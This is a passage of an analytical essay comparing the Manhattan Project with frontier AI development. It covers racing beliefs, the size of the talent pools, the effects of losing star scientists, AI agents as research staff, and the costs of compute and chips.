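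In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) calls this a mistaken race. He gives two reasons for the German decision besides the expectation that a bomb would come too late for the war: the work needed materials and labour that Germany wanted for other weapons, and Werner Heisenberg couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

The Allies could have learned more about the German programme than they did. Ord finds it surprising that they spied on it so little, given how much effort they put into sabotaging its heavy water. Some clues were public, and Rudolf Peierls later recalled checking the lecture lists of German universities during the war and finding most physicists teaching their usual subjects in their usual places. In November 1944 an American mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far behind. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish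 physicist at Los Alamos, left around the end of that year because he saw no further reason for the work. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the project tested its first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

Fear of Germany explains why many scientists joined the bomb project much better than it explains why they finished it. By 1945 the Army had nearly completed the bomb and the war with Japan was still going on, so the work could continue without its original justification.

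Belfield thinks the scientists' advocacy may have brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade, but that is a guess and probably a high one. Barak (2023), in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, expects that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have arrived several years later, with several countries probably building it at about the same time. Physicists in at least six countries had seen that a bomb might be possible soon after fission was discovered. The mistake was also not obvious in 1942. A government that believed there was even a modest chance of a German bomb could reasonably have funded its own programme as a precaution, though the argument for doing so was much weaker by the end of 1944.

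The Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, believed them and worked 70-hour weeks on the problem. In 1961 a new estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles and the United States about 40. Belfield chose these cases because they were mistakes, so they don't show how often people wrongly believe they are in a race. He also notes that American officials erred in the opposite direction when they expected the Soviets to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb.

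### Can AI labs judge their rivals better?

AI companies can track some of their rivals' progress because the models are sold commercially. A competitor can buy access on the day of release and run whatever tests it likes. American physicists during the Second World War had no such way to test Heisenberg's reactor. Staff who change employers also bring a fair idea of how their former colleagues' work is going.

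Belfield worries that Americans will start a crash programme because they believe China is about to reach AGI first. These measurements could correct that fear if it is exaggerated, because they at least let Americans compare models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157.3, a level that OpenAI had passed in March. Anyone who claimed that Moonshot was ahead then would have to explain why its best public model was four months behind.

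A lab's best model may not be public. Epoch AI lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind, but has no score for either. It also warns that developers can train models for particular tests, which makes some look more capable than they are. Both problems are worse for a company trying to predict what a rival will have next year.

Intentions are even harder to observe than capabilities. In 1942 the Allies needed to know whether the German government was willing to pay for a bomb, and they couldn't have learned that from even a perfect test of German physics. Today, nobody can tell from an AI model's test score whether a Chinese company or government has decided on a crash effort to build AGI. Spending on chips and data centres would be better evidence, although a company that just wants more customers buys the same things.

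Better information about competitors might not make AI companies more cautious. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, danger increases as teams learn more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Manhattan Project scientists might have felt less pressure if they had learned in 1942 that Germany had dropped out of the race. But an AI company that checks on its competitors will usually find one that is only a few months behind or already ahead.

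## Is the AI talent pool too large for a few hundred people to matter?

A lab can replace researchers who leave only if other people can do their work. People who doubt that experts could control the pace of AI often compare a narrow count from the 1940s with a very broad one from today. They set the small community of physicists that the bomb programmes relied on against the hundreds of thousands of people who now work on AI.

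### Physicists in 1940

Nobody knows exactly how many physicists the United States had in 1940. In *American Physicists in the current quarter century* (1956), White estimated that about 20,000 Americans were by then qualified to do serious work in physics and that probably more than 6,000 had doctorates. He warned that there was no general agreement on who counted as a physicist.

Most of those doctorates were recent. According to the optics society Optica, American universities awarded about 150 physics doctorates a year just before the war, far fewer during it, and about 500 a year by 1951. On those figures, they awarded roughly 3,800 between 1941 and 1955, which leaves about 2,200 people who already had one at the end of 1940. The true number was probably a bit higher, since some of the older physicists had died by 1956. The pool is also bigger if it includes physicists without doctorates.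 White mentions a study from just after the war that covered some 7,000 physicists, many of whom can't have had doctorates.

Refugees from Europe added few people to this pool, but they included some of the best. Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (2018) traced 126 physicists from a list that exiled German academics compiled in 1936 to help dismissed colleagues find work. Of these, 30 went to the United States and 36 to Britain. The magazine counted only the first country where each person worked after leaving Germany for good, so Edward Teller is counted under Britain, though he later worked at Los Alamos. Enrico Fermi, who came from Italy, isn't on the list. The historian Spencer Weart, in the American Institute of Physics' *The Last Fifty Years* (1976), says that more than a hundred of the world's finest physicists found refuge in the United States. That would be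 about 5 per cent of the American physicists with doctorates.

Physics Today also cites a finding that German universities dismissed 15 per cent of their physicists, who had accounted for 64 per cent of all citations to German physics. The Nuclear Museum says 25 per cent lost their jobs, so the share dismissed, too, probably depends on who counts as a physicist. Weart still thinks the United States would have equalled any country in physics by 1940 without the refugees, because it was training so many good physicists of its own.

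The bomb project could not take every relevant scientist because, as Ord notes, radar needed scientists too. Martin and Halina therefore overstate the case when they write that the United States, once it entered the war, could conscript almost everyone with the most relevant talents into building the bomb. The shortage of scientists also affected schools, and a history by AAPT, the association of American physics teachers, describes wartime committees on the "manpower problem" and on how to train more physicists. The 6,000 to 10,000 scientists who worked on the bomb outnumbered the country's physicists with doctorates, so many must have been chemists, metallurgists or people straight out of college.

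### AI researchers today

Conference authors are the easiest AI researchers to count. The *Global AI Talent Report 2019*, by Jean-François Gagné and colleagues, found that 22,400 people had published at at least one of 21 leading AI conferences in 2018. The number must be much higher now, since NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. But most conference authors have never trained a large language model. An author may be a student who ran one experiment for a paper on medical images.

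Counts of industry staff are a closer measure of the talent pool. Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models (2025) lists about 3,300 authors for one company alone, but the list is so long that it seems to include everyone who helped with the product, rather than only experts.

The smallest group is people who have worked on a frontier training run. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) has an unusually clear rule for who counts as a contributor. Core contributors worked on the model for at least two-thirds of the project, and other contributors for at least a fifth. The report names more than 500 people, fewer than half of them core contributors. DeepSeek's report on V3 names about 200, including people who labelled data or worked on business and compliance.

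If ten developers at or near the frontier each employ 200 to 300 people with this kind of experience, there are 2,000 to 3,000 such people in the world. That is a guess, and people in the industry often guess lower. In May 2025 Reuters reported estimates of between a few dozen and about a thousand elite researchers, with no definition of "elite".

| Group | Size | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| US physicists with doctorates, 1940 | about 2,200 | Worked back from White's 1956 estimate |
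| US physicists, broader definition | about 7,000 | Covered by a study just after the war |
| Scientists on the bomb | 6,000–10,000 | All sciences |
| AI conference authors, 2018 | 22,400 | Anyone with a paper at one of 21 conferences, worldwide |
| Gemini 2.5 authors | about 3,300 | Everyone the report credits |
| Llama 3 contributors | more than 500 | At least a fifth of the project |
| People with frontier training experience | 2,000–3,000 | A guess, worldwide |

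AI has at least ten times as many people with research training as American physics had in 1940, though the AI figure covers the whole world. The number of people who have helped train a frontier model is about the same as the number of research-trained physicists in America in 1940. Those physicists had no equivalent experience, because nobody had yet built a reactor or a bomb.

Experience of training frontier models also becomes less scarce quite quickly, and the shortage is of people who can build the next model. In an OpenAI video from April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team said the model had taken hundreds of people to build, but five to ten could probably retrain GPT-4, which was then two years old.

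Employers can face a shortage of people even when the pool is growing fast. The number of American physicists with doctorates nearly tripled between 1940 and 1956, yet White wrote that demand exceeded supply by so much that trying to measure the gap was "almost hopeless".

### Removing the top 300

Suppose the 300 best people in a field all stop work and their employers have to replace them with the next 300. We can see how far the minimum standard falls by comparing the 600th-best person with the 300th-best.

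If ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), whether a few hundred people matter depends on the size of the pool. This table measures ability in standard deviations above the pool's average.

| Size of pool | 300th best | 600th best | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 5,000 | 1.55 | 1.17 | 0.38 |
| 500,000 | 3.24 | 3.04 | 0.20 |

On a scale like IQ, where one standard deviation is 15 points, the bar falls by about 6 points in the pool of 5,000 and 3 points in the pool of 500,000. Making the pool 100 times larger only halves the fall. The bar falls by nearly 8 points in the pool of 2,000, which is close to the number of American physicists with doctorates in 1940 and to the low guess for the number of people with frontier training experience today.

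Under a power law, a larger pool doesn't reduce the proportional fall at all. In a power law, the share of people with ability above x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ, where a smaller a means bigger differences at the top. The ability of the kth-best person in a pool of N is then roughly proportional to (N/k)^(1/a), and the comparison becomes:

600th best / 300th best = (N/600)^(1/a) ÷ (N/300)^(1/a) = (1/2)^(1/a)

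The size of the pool, N, cancels out, so if a is 2, the bar falls by 29 per cent whether the pool has 5,000 people or 500,000.

Scientific output looks more like a power law than a bell curve, as the German citation figures suggest. But output depends on more than ability. A scientist with one early success gets more money, better students and more attention, which lead to further successes. In AI, the researcher with the most compute can run the most experiments. If much of the gap between the best-known researchers and the rest comes from advantages like these, a replacement given the same job and compute would close part of it.

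A larger pool does help in absolute terms. If both pools have the same average and spread of ability, even the 600th-best person in the pool of 500,000 is far above the 300th-best in the pool of 5,000. But the average and spread may differ, because a field that grows a hundredfold in a few years probably takes in many people who would not have got in before. The calculation also leaves out experience, which may matter more than ability in the first year after a mass departure.

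### What happened when scientists disappeared

Economists have studied real losses of this kind. They needed losses that were unrelated to how the work was going. Scientists moving to other jobs didn't meet that requirement, because good scientists often leave departments that are already declining.

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of officials, including academics, who had a Jewish grandparent or opposed the party. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, used the dismissals to measure what scientists contributed to their departments, and Allied bombing to measure what buildings and equipment contributed. Losing 10 per cent of a department's scientific talent reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. An equivalent loss of facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the departments recovered. Output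 fell much more in departments that lost star scientists.

Some of that damage occurred simply because a department with fewer scientists publishes fewer papers. In an earlier study, *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany and found no sign that they did worse after losing colleagues in their own departments. Germany lost the work that the dismissed scientists would have done there, but other countries gained at least some of it. Similarly, when researchers move between AI labs, their old employer may suffer for years while the field as a whole progresses at much the same speed.

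*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measures how co-authors' output changes when a scientist dies and so can't continue the work elsewhere. From about 10,000 elite American life scientists, roughly the top 5 per cent, it identifies 112 who died suddenly at 67 or younger while still active in research. It compares their co-authors with similar co-authors of stars who lived. The two groups' output followed the same path before the deaths. Afterwards, the co-authors who had lost a star published 5 to 8 per cent less, adjusted for quality, and never caught up.

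The stars had an average of 47 co-authors each in the data, so the combined loss was about the output of two to four average co-authors, plus whatever the star would have produced. That loss is real, but small for the death of someone with 139 papers and more than 8,000 citations.

The pattern of losses suggests that the co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas. Those who worked on topics closest to the star's lost the most. Recent collaborators lost only slightly more than the rest, and the difference could have been chance, so losing help on joint projects doesn't explain the result. Co-authors also didn't lose more if the star had good connections at the agency that funds most American medical research. In another study of star deaths, Si and Wang (2026) similarly found that high-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators who thought along similar lines.

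The result changes if we look at the whole field instead of only the star's collaborators. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 stars who died while still active. In the small subfields where they had worked, papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent compared with similar subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the rise added more papers than the fall removed. Within five years outsiders had made up the loss. Their papers were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many drew on ideas from other fields. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading scientist who was still alive.

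The authors warn against applying this finding to sciences such as particle physics, which need so much specialised equipment that a handful of teams dominate. That weakens it as evidence that no few hundred people are indispensable in frontier AI, which is much closer to particle physics than to most medical research. An outsider with a new idea about proteins can apply for a grant and start work, but properly testing a new idea about training large models takes a great deal of compute. Anyone who replaced a lost AI researcher would therefore probably have to come from inside the labs.

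The stars in these studies also died one at a time, in hundreds of different subfields. If 300 leading AI researchers stopped together, many of the people best able to replace any one of them would have stopped too. The Nazi dismissals come closest to a mass loss, and the departments they hit hardest had not recovered decades later.

### What the pay offers prove

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large. The New York Times later reported that Meta had recruited Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, with a package of about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock-based pay for 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee.

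These figures show that at least one very rich company thought it couldn't hire equally good people for less in the time it had, but not that AI progress would have slowed without them. Meta spent about $70 billion on data centres and other capital equipment in 2025. If Deitke's package was worth $62.5 million a year, he would earn it back by making that spending 0.1 per cent more productive. A company with a budget this size can rationally pay that much for someone only slightly better than the next candidate. It may also be paying for what a recruit knows about a competitor's methods, or to hinder the competitor.

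Average pay at OpenAI may be more informative than the record-breaking offers, because it covers thousands of people. It could mean that competent staff are scarce at every level. But pay in shares also rises with the company's value, whether or not staff have become harder to find.

Meta's hiring has had mixed results so far. The company recruited dozens of well-known researchers in the summer of 2025, and the new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Money, compute and well-known researchers were not enough to put Meta at the top of Epoch AI's index within a year, though nobody knows how it would have done without the new staff.

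### Training new people

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that his staff were mostly new graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students on placements, and people a few years out of education, not mysterious geniuses. He said that one of the company's main technical ideas, a way of cutting the memory a model needs when it runs, began as one young researcher's personal interest.

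*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, examines the backgrounds of the researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China.

This is strong evidence that a company can build a model close to the best without hiring from the leading labs. It is weaker evidence that a company could take the lead this way, because DeepSeek's staff had the published methods and the example of OpenAI's models. American nuclear physics after the war also grew mainly by recruiting young physicists. White reports a 1951 survey in which about 60 per cent of nuclear and quantum physicists were under 35, which suggested that new graduates had expanded the field more than people moving from other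 specialities.

DeepSeek released V3 about a year and a half after its founding in 2023, with a core of staff from the investment fund that owned it. A team like this couldn't take over within weeks of a mass departure. But if labs can train capable people in a year or two, losing a few hundred would set the field back by about that much at most, provided enough experienced people remained to teach the replacements. The physicists' employers didn't have this option during the war, when universities were producing fewer doctorates each year.

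### What happened after senior departures

OpenAI has lost an unusually large number of senior staff. In 2024 it lost Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Bob McGrew, its chief research officer; Mira Murati, its chief technology officer; John Schulman, who led much of its work on training models with human feedback; and Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT paper. OpenAI still released o1, o3 and GPT-5 over the following year or so and ranked first on Epoch's index for most of that time, which suggests that these people were easier to replace than the implosion specialists at Los Alamos.

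Google's record is harder to interpret. The eight researchers who wrote the Transformer paper had all left by 2023, and OpenAI had overtaken the company by then. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid the start-up Character.AI $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back one of the eight, Noam Shazeer, to help lead Gemini. Seven months later Gemini 2.5 Pro beat OpenAI's o1. Shazeer may have made a big difference, or Google may have caught up because it had more compute than almost anyone and had been working on Gemini since 2023.

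Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026. The company still released Grok 4.6 that August, though none of its models has led the index.

These cases suggest that no single researcher or group of five or six was indispensable to a large lab. But the cases are biased towards that conclusion. A model can take a year or more to develop, so the people who left OpenAI in 2024 had already done some of the work on its next releases. People may also be more likely to leave once their part is done or a colleague can take over. And every lab that lost people could recruit from the others, which it could not do if researchers at all of them stopped work together.

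### AI systems as research staff

Wartime weapons programmes could only add scientists by finding or training them, while AI companies can now also add AI systems, which they can copy as many times as their compute allows.

The companies' own figures suggest rapid change. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) says that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. This doesn't mean Claude did a similar share of the research, since someone still has to decide what to build. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That figure is more relevant, but it is based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

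OpenAI (September 2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities. The announcement relies on OpenAI's own measurements, and according to Help Net Security (September 2026), humans had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

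Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) ran an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers judged the agents' results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

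Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge an answer harshly if it differs from theirs. Newer models have also come out since the test. Still, the results fit the companies' own descriptions quite well. The agents can do much of what Ord calls grind, but people still supply much of the judgement about which questions to ask and whether an answer is good.

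If that is right, automation could make some experts harder to replace for a while. Suppose a researcher spends 80 per cent of the week on engineering and 20 per cent on choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If agents take over all of the engineering, the researcher can run five projects in the time one used to take. A lab that loses this person then loses five projects instead of one. Bad judgement also wastes more computing power, because agents can fill a data centre with pointless experiments much faster than a human team could.

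But the same arithmetic also helps the employer. A lab that wanted to run only as many projects as before would need a fifth of the researchers, and could fill those posts with the best of its existing staff. It would struggle to fill them only if good research judgement were much rarer than engineering skill, or if it had expanded its work so much that it needed every researcher with good judgement it could find. The labs do seem to be expanding, but compute limits how many experiments they can run at once, however many agents they have.

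AI models may soon have the judgement that labs now rely on human experts for. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, a company could replace a departing expert by running another copy of a model, whereas wartime weapons programmes had no such way to replace a physicist. Until then, a lab whose leading researchers quit would still have its AI agents, but the remaining managers might struggle to tell which of the agents' results to believe.

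## What changes when the main physical input can be bought?

Whoever replaces a departed AI researcher, whether a person or an AI agent, needs compute, which an AI company can rent or buy. The wartime physicists needed uranium-235 or plutonium, and nobody sold either.

### Materials that only a state could make

Natural uranium was for sale. According to Ord, the American uranium bomb used about 10 tonnes of it and the plutonium programme about 500 tonnes. In September 1942 the Army bought more than 1,000 tonnes of rich Congolese ore from a Belgian mining company, which had shipped it to New York two years earlier and stored it in a warehouse on Staten Island.

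Turning ore into bomb material required plants that no company had a reason to build, because the product had no commercial customers and almost all of the money had to be spent before the plants produced any material. Construction accounted for about two-thirds of the American programme's spending and 89 per cent of spending at the K-25 enrichment plant.

The plants also competed with the rest of the war effort for metal, machinery and labour, which the War Production Board rationed through priority ratings. According to Vincent Jones's official Army history (1985), General Groves won the right in September 1942 to use AAA, an emergency rating above all the others, whenever a shortage held up an order. Routine orders had a lower rating until July 1944, when they moved up to AA-1. Ord says, less precisely, that the project got a rating of AA-1 in September 1942. Copper was so scarce that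 the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver for the magnets at Oak Ridge.

The United States and Britain also tried to control the supply of uranium, and by the end of the war they held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. Ord thinks their control could never have lasted, because low-grade ore is so common. The Soviet Union found enough uranium to test a bomb in 1949.

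The physicists depended on the state for materials. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard needed a $6,000 government grant in 1940 to buy graphite for their experiments. Once the plants were running, the Army owned all the plutonium in the country, so a physicist who fell out with Groves couldn't continue the work elsewhere.

But the Army's monopoly on fissile material also made the physicists inside the project harder to replace, because nobody outside could get experience with it. Los Alamos learned that plutonium wouldn't work in a gun-type bomb only in the spring of 1944, when it tested samples from a reactor at Oak Ridge. Even an excellent metallurgist or explosives expert at a university could not have discovered the problem or practised solving it.

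### Chips by the hour

Most AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia sells most of them, while Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. A developer can buy chips, rent them by the hour from a cloud company, or sign a contract for several years' supply.

Hourly rental prices depend on the chip and on who is measuring. In mid-October 2026, Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In late November, the newer B200 cost about $9.52 an hour and the B300 $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These are rough figures from a young market. S&P Global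 Energy, whose Platts division has long published reference prices for commodities, now publishes daily reference prices for renting four Nvidia chips.

Chip rents rose sharply in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases since January of 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100. The figures come through Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, so the rise for the four-year-old H100 suggests that demand has outgrown supply.

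Renting chips by the hour suits a small experiment. A frontier lab needs tens of thousands of connected chips for months, so it often signs contracts before the data centre is ready. Anthropic disclosed its contracts in October 2026, when it published a prospectus for its public share offering. The table lists some of the largest, from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

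| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (Google's chips) | about $161 billion | five-year leases | Only if Broadcom defaults |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | 2026–2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | 2026–2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
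| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | 2026–2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |

Tom's Hardware puts the deals Anthropic named at a total of $782 billion to $807 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, most of them for compute, with about half due through 2030. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reports that Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and similar investments at the end of June. The company therefore has to earn or raise most of the money it has committed, and some of the contracts require it to pay even for compute it doesn't use.

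### What does a frontier training run cost?

The leading American labs don't publish the cost of individual training runs, but we can make a rough estimate for one model. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) put the training compute of xAI's Grok 3, the largest run known at the time, at about 4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the share Berg and Ho assume, the run would take:

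4 × 10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 280 million chip-hours

At October 2026 H100 prices, that comes to between $0.8 billion and $1 billion. Finishing the run in 100 days would take about 116,000 chips. The estimate would be roughly halved if the developer used less precise arithmetic throughout, because the H100 does it twice as fast. The largest runs of 2026 may well have cost more.

A single training run is also only part of what a lab spends on compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of compute on training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, including experiments, failed attempts and employees' use of Claude.

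A company can evidently train a model near the frontier for much less than the largest models cost to train. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, about a hundredth of the figure for Grok 3, and priced them at $5.6 million. That sum covered only the final run, not salaries or earlier experiments.

### More money than the bomb

At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, which Berg and Ho convert to about $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 by the Financial Times's count, roughly six times the Manhattan Project figure. The total had changed little by the end of October, when it stood at $720–740 billion according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which puts actual spending in the third quarter at more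 than $210 billion.

The comparison overstates the companies' spending relative to the bomb's. The $122 billion is a share of one country's economy, whereas the four companies build data centres around the world. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* treats the entire sum as AI spending, but Amazon also builds warehouses and all four run services that have little to do with AI. Even if only a quarter of the money went on AI in the United States, that would be about $180 billion, still well above the bomb's share of GDP.

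In 2019 Martin and Halina argued that only a wealthy state could fund a technical project on the scale of the atomic bomb, and then probably only in wartime. They pointed out that Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993 when its expected cost reached $12 billion. They thought worldwide spending on AI over several decades might match what was spent on the bomb, but spread across many projects.

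Martin and Halina were wrong about who would pay. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each plan to spend more than $122 billion in 2026, without being forced to by a war. Martin and Halina's examples were projects that had nothing to sell before they were finished. The collider would have produced knowledge, and a half-built bomb was useless. An AI company can sell this year's model to help pay for the next one, and Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

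War made the Manhattan Project easier to fund, an advantage that a company with customers doesn't have. According to Ord, the whole bomb programme cost as much as nine days of American war spending. It fit easily into the wartime budget, though it would have stood out in peacetime.

Martin and Halina's point about concentration has held up better. Data centres also run search engines, advertising and other companies' software, so Microsoft's $170 billion of spending doesn't all go towards building one model. A single lab is a fairer comparison with the bomb programme. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, or about $18 billion a year. As a share of GDP, that is about a seventh of the bomb programme's peak spending. Adjusted only for inflation, it is close to what the programme spent in 1944, which was roughly $20 billion in today's money.

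The gap in spending as a share of GDP may not last. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, though that was more than twice the company's yearly revenue at its second-quarter pace. If Anthropic can pay, its yearly spending on compute will come close to the bomb project's peak as a share of GDP and will be more than three times the roughly $30 billion, in today's money, that the whole project cost.

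Buying the main physical input makes AI companies depend on investors in a way the Manhattan Project never did, although Groves had to worry about Congress after the war. In October 2026 Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of its market value in a day after disappointing results, the Business Times reported. Bank of America expects the largest data centre companies to spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027 and to run about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. They can borrow the difference only while lenders believe that AI will be profitable.

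### What money can't buy quickly

Anyone with a credit card can rent an H100 for an afternoon, but very few organisations can pay for a run like Grok 3's. Even organisations with enough money often have to wait. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it could serve. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

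Compute also has few sellers, and some of them compete with their customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and that both, along with Microsoft, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. Anthropic buys from several suppliers, which makes it harder for any one of them to cut off its supply.

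Buying from several chip designers doesn't help much if they all use the same manufacturer. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. It needs machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes to print the finest patterns on those chips. AI chips also need very fast memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply almost all of it. SK Hynix announced in October 2025 that it had sold its whole output for 2026. A new customer with plenty of money still has to wait until a supplier builds another factory or an existing customer gives up its place in the queue.

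Electricity is another limit. In 2025 Berg and Ho calculated that an American project with the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which they thought possible by the end of 2027, would need 7.4 gigawatts. New York City uses an average of 5.7. They cite earlier work that found power plants of more than 3 gigawatts take about five years to build, whereas xAI assembled its first large cluster of chips in about four months. They expect the government could get power faster by using the Defense Production Act to move its orders to the front of the queue, much as Groves did with his AAA rating. Companies without that help have to find a site that already has power or bring their own generators. S&P Global Energy cites an estimate that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of extra data centre capacity by the end of 2030.

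Some buyers can't legally get the chips at any price. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. In October 2023 the United States banned exports of the H800 to China too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

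The export controls have a large gap. LaC News24 reports that American rules forbid selling or shipping the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but don't stop those companies from using such chips remotely. A Chinese lab can therefore rent access to the chips in another country, an option that wartime weapons programmes didn't have with enriched uranium.

Export controls resemble the attempt to corner uranium ore, since both were meant to keep a rival short of something it needs. The ore strategy failed because uranium is found in so many places. Advanced chip factories are much rarer than uranium deposits and hard to copy, so control over chips may last longer. The controls make compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese labs, but DeepSeek got close to the frontier anyway. Its engineers had to make better use of each chip, which probably made their skills more valuable to the company.

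### How much goes on people?

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough comparison with the wartime budget. The company spent $4.8 billion on staff in the first nine months of 2026, including $1.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That leaves about $3.1 billion for staff in the first half, when compute cost $8.95 billion. Staff therefore made up about 26 per cent of the combined spending.

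Staff's true share is higher, because Anthropic hadn't yet recorded the cost of much of the stock it had promised to employees. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that $2.9 billion of this cost had built up by the end of June, with another $23.7 billion to come over the next few years. If the whole $2.9 billion belonged to the first half of 2026, the most extreme assumption, staff would account for 40 per cent.

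In the wartime programme, Los Alamos and other research accounted for 8 per cent of spending. Staff therefore seem to make up a much larger share of an AI lab's costs than scientists did of the bomb's. But the categories don't match well. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees include salespeople and lawyers. The wartime 8 per cent covered equipment and buildings as well as salaries, while much of the money for Oak Ridge went on construction workers' wages. Wartime scientists also worked for fairly ordinary pay, whereas AI researchers can get competing offers. A higher share for staff may therefore reflect their bargaining power more than their contribution.

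Nearly all the uranium-235 from Oak Ridge went into the Hiroshima bomb. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic uses at least two-thirds of its compute for training, research and internal work, and at most 27 per cent to serve customers. The exact split matters less than what the input is used for. AI researchers use compute as laboratory equipment as well as raw material, since testing a new training method usually means running it.

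### Experts without compute

Some experts have still improved frontier AI without much compute. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo published FlashAttention, which lets Transformers do the same calculations while moving far less data in and out of a chip's memory. In 2023 a Stanford group published a simpler method of training models on people's preferences, and Meta used it for Llama 3. Both ideas worked in tests a university could afford. But because the inventors had already published their methods, they could not hold back the labs that used them.

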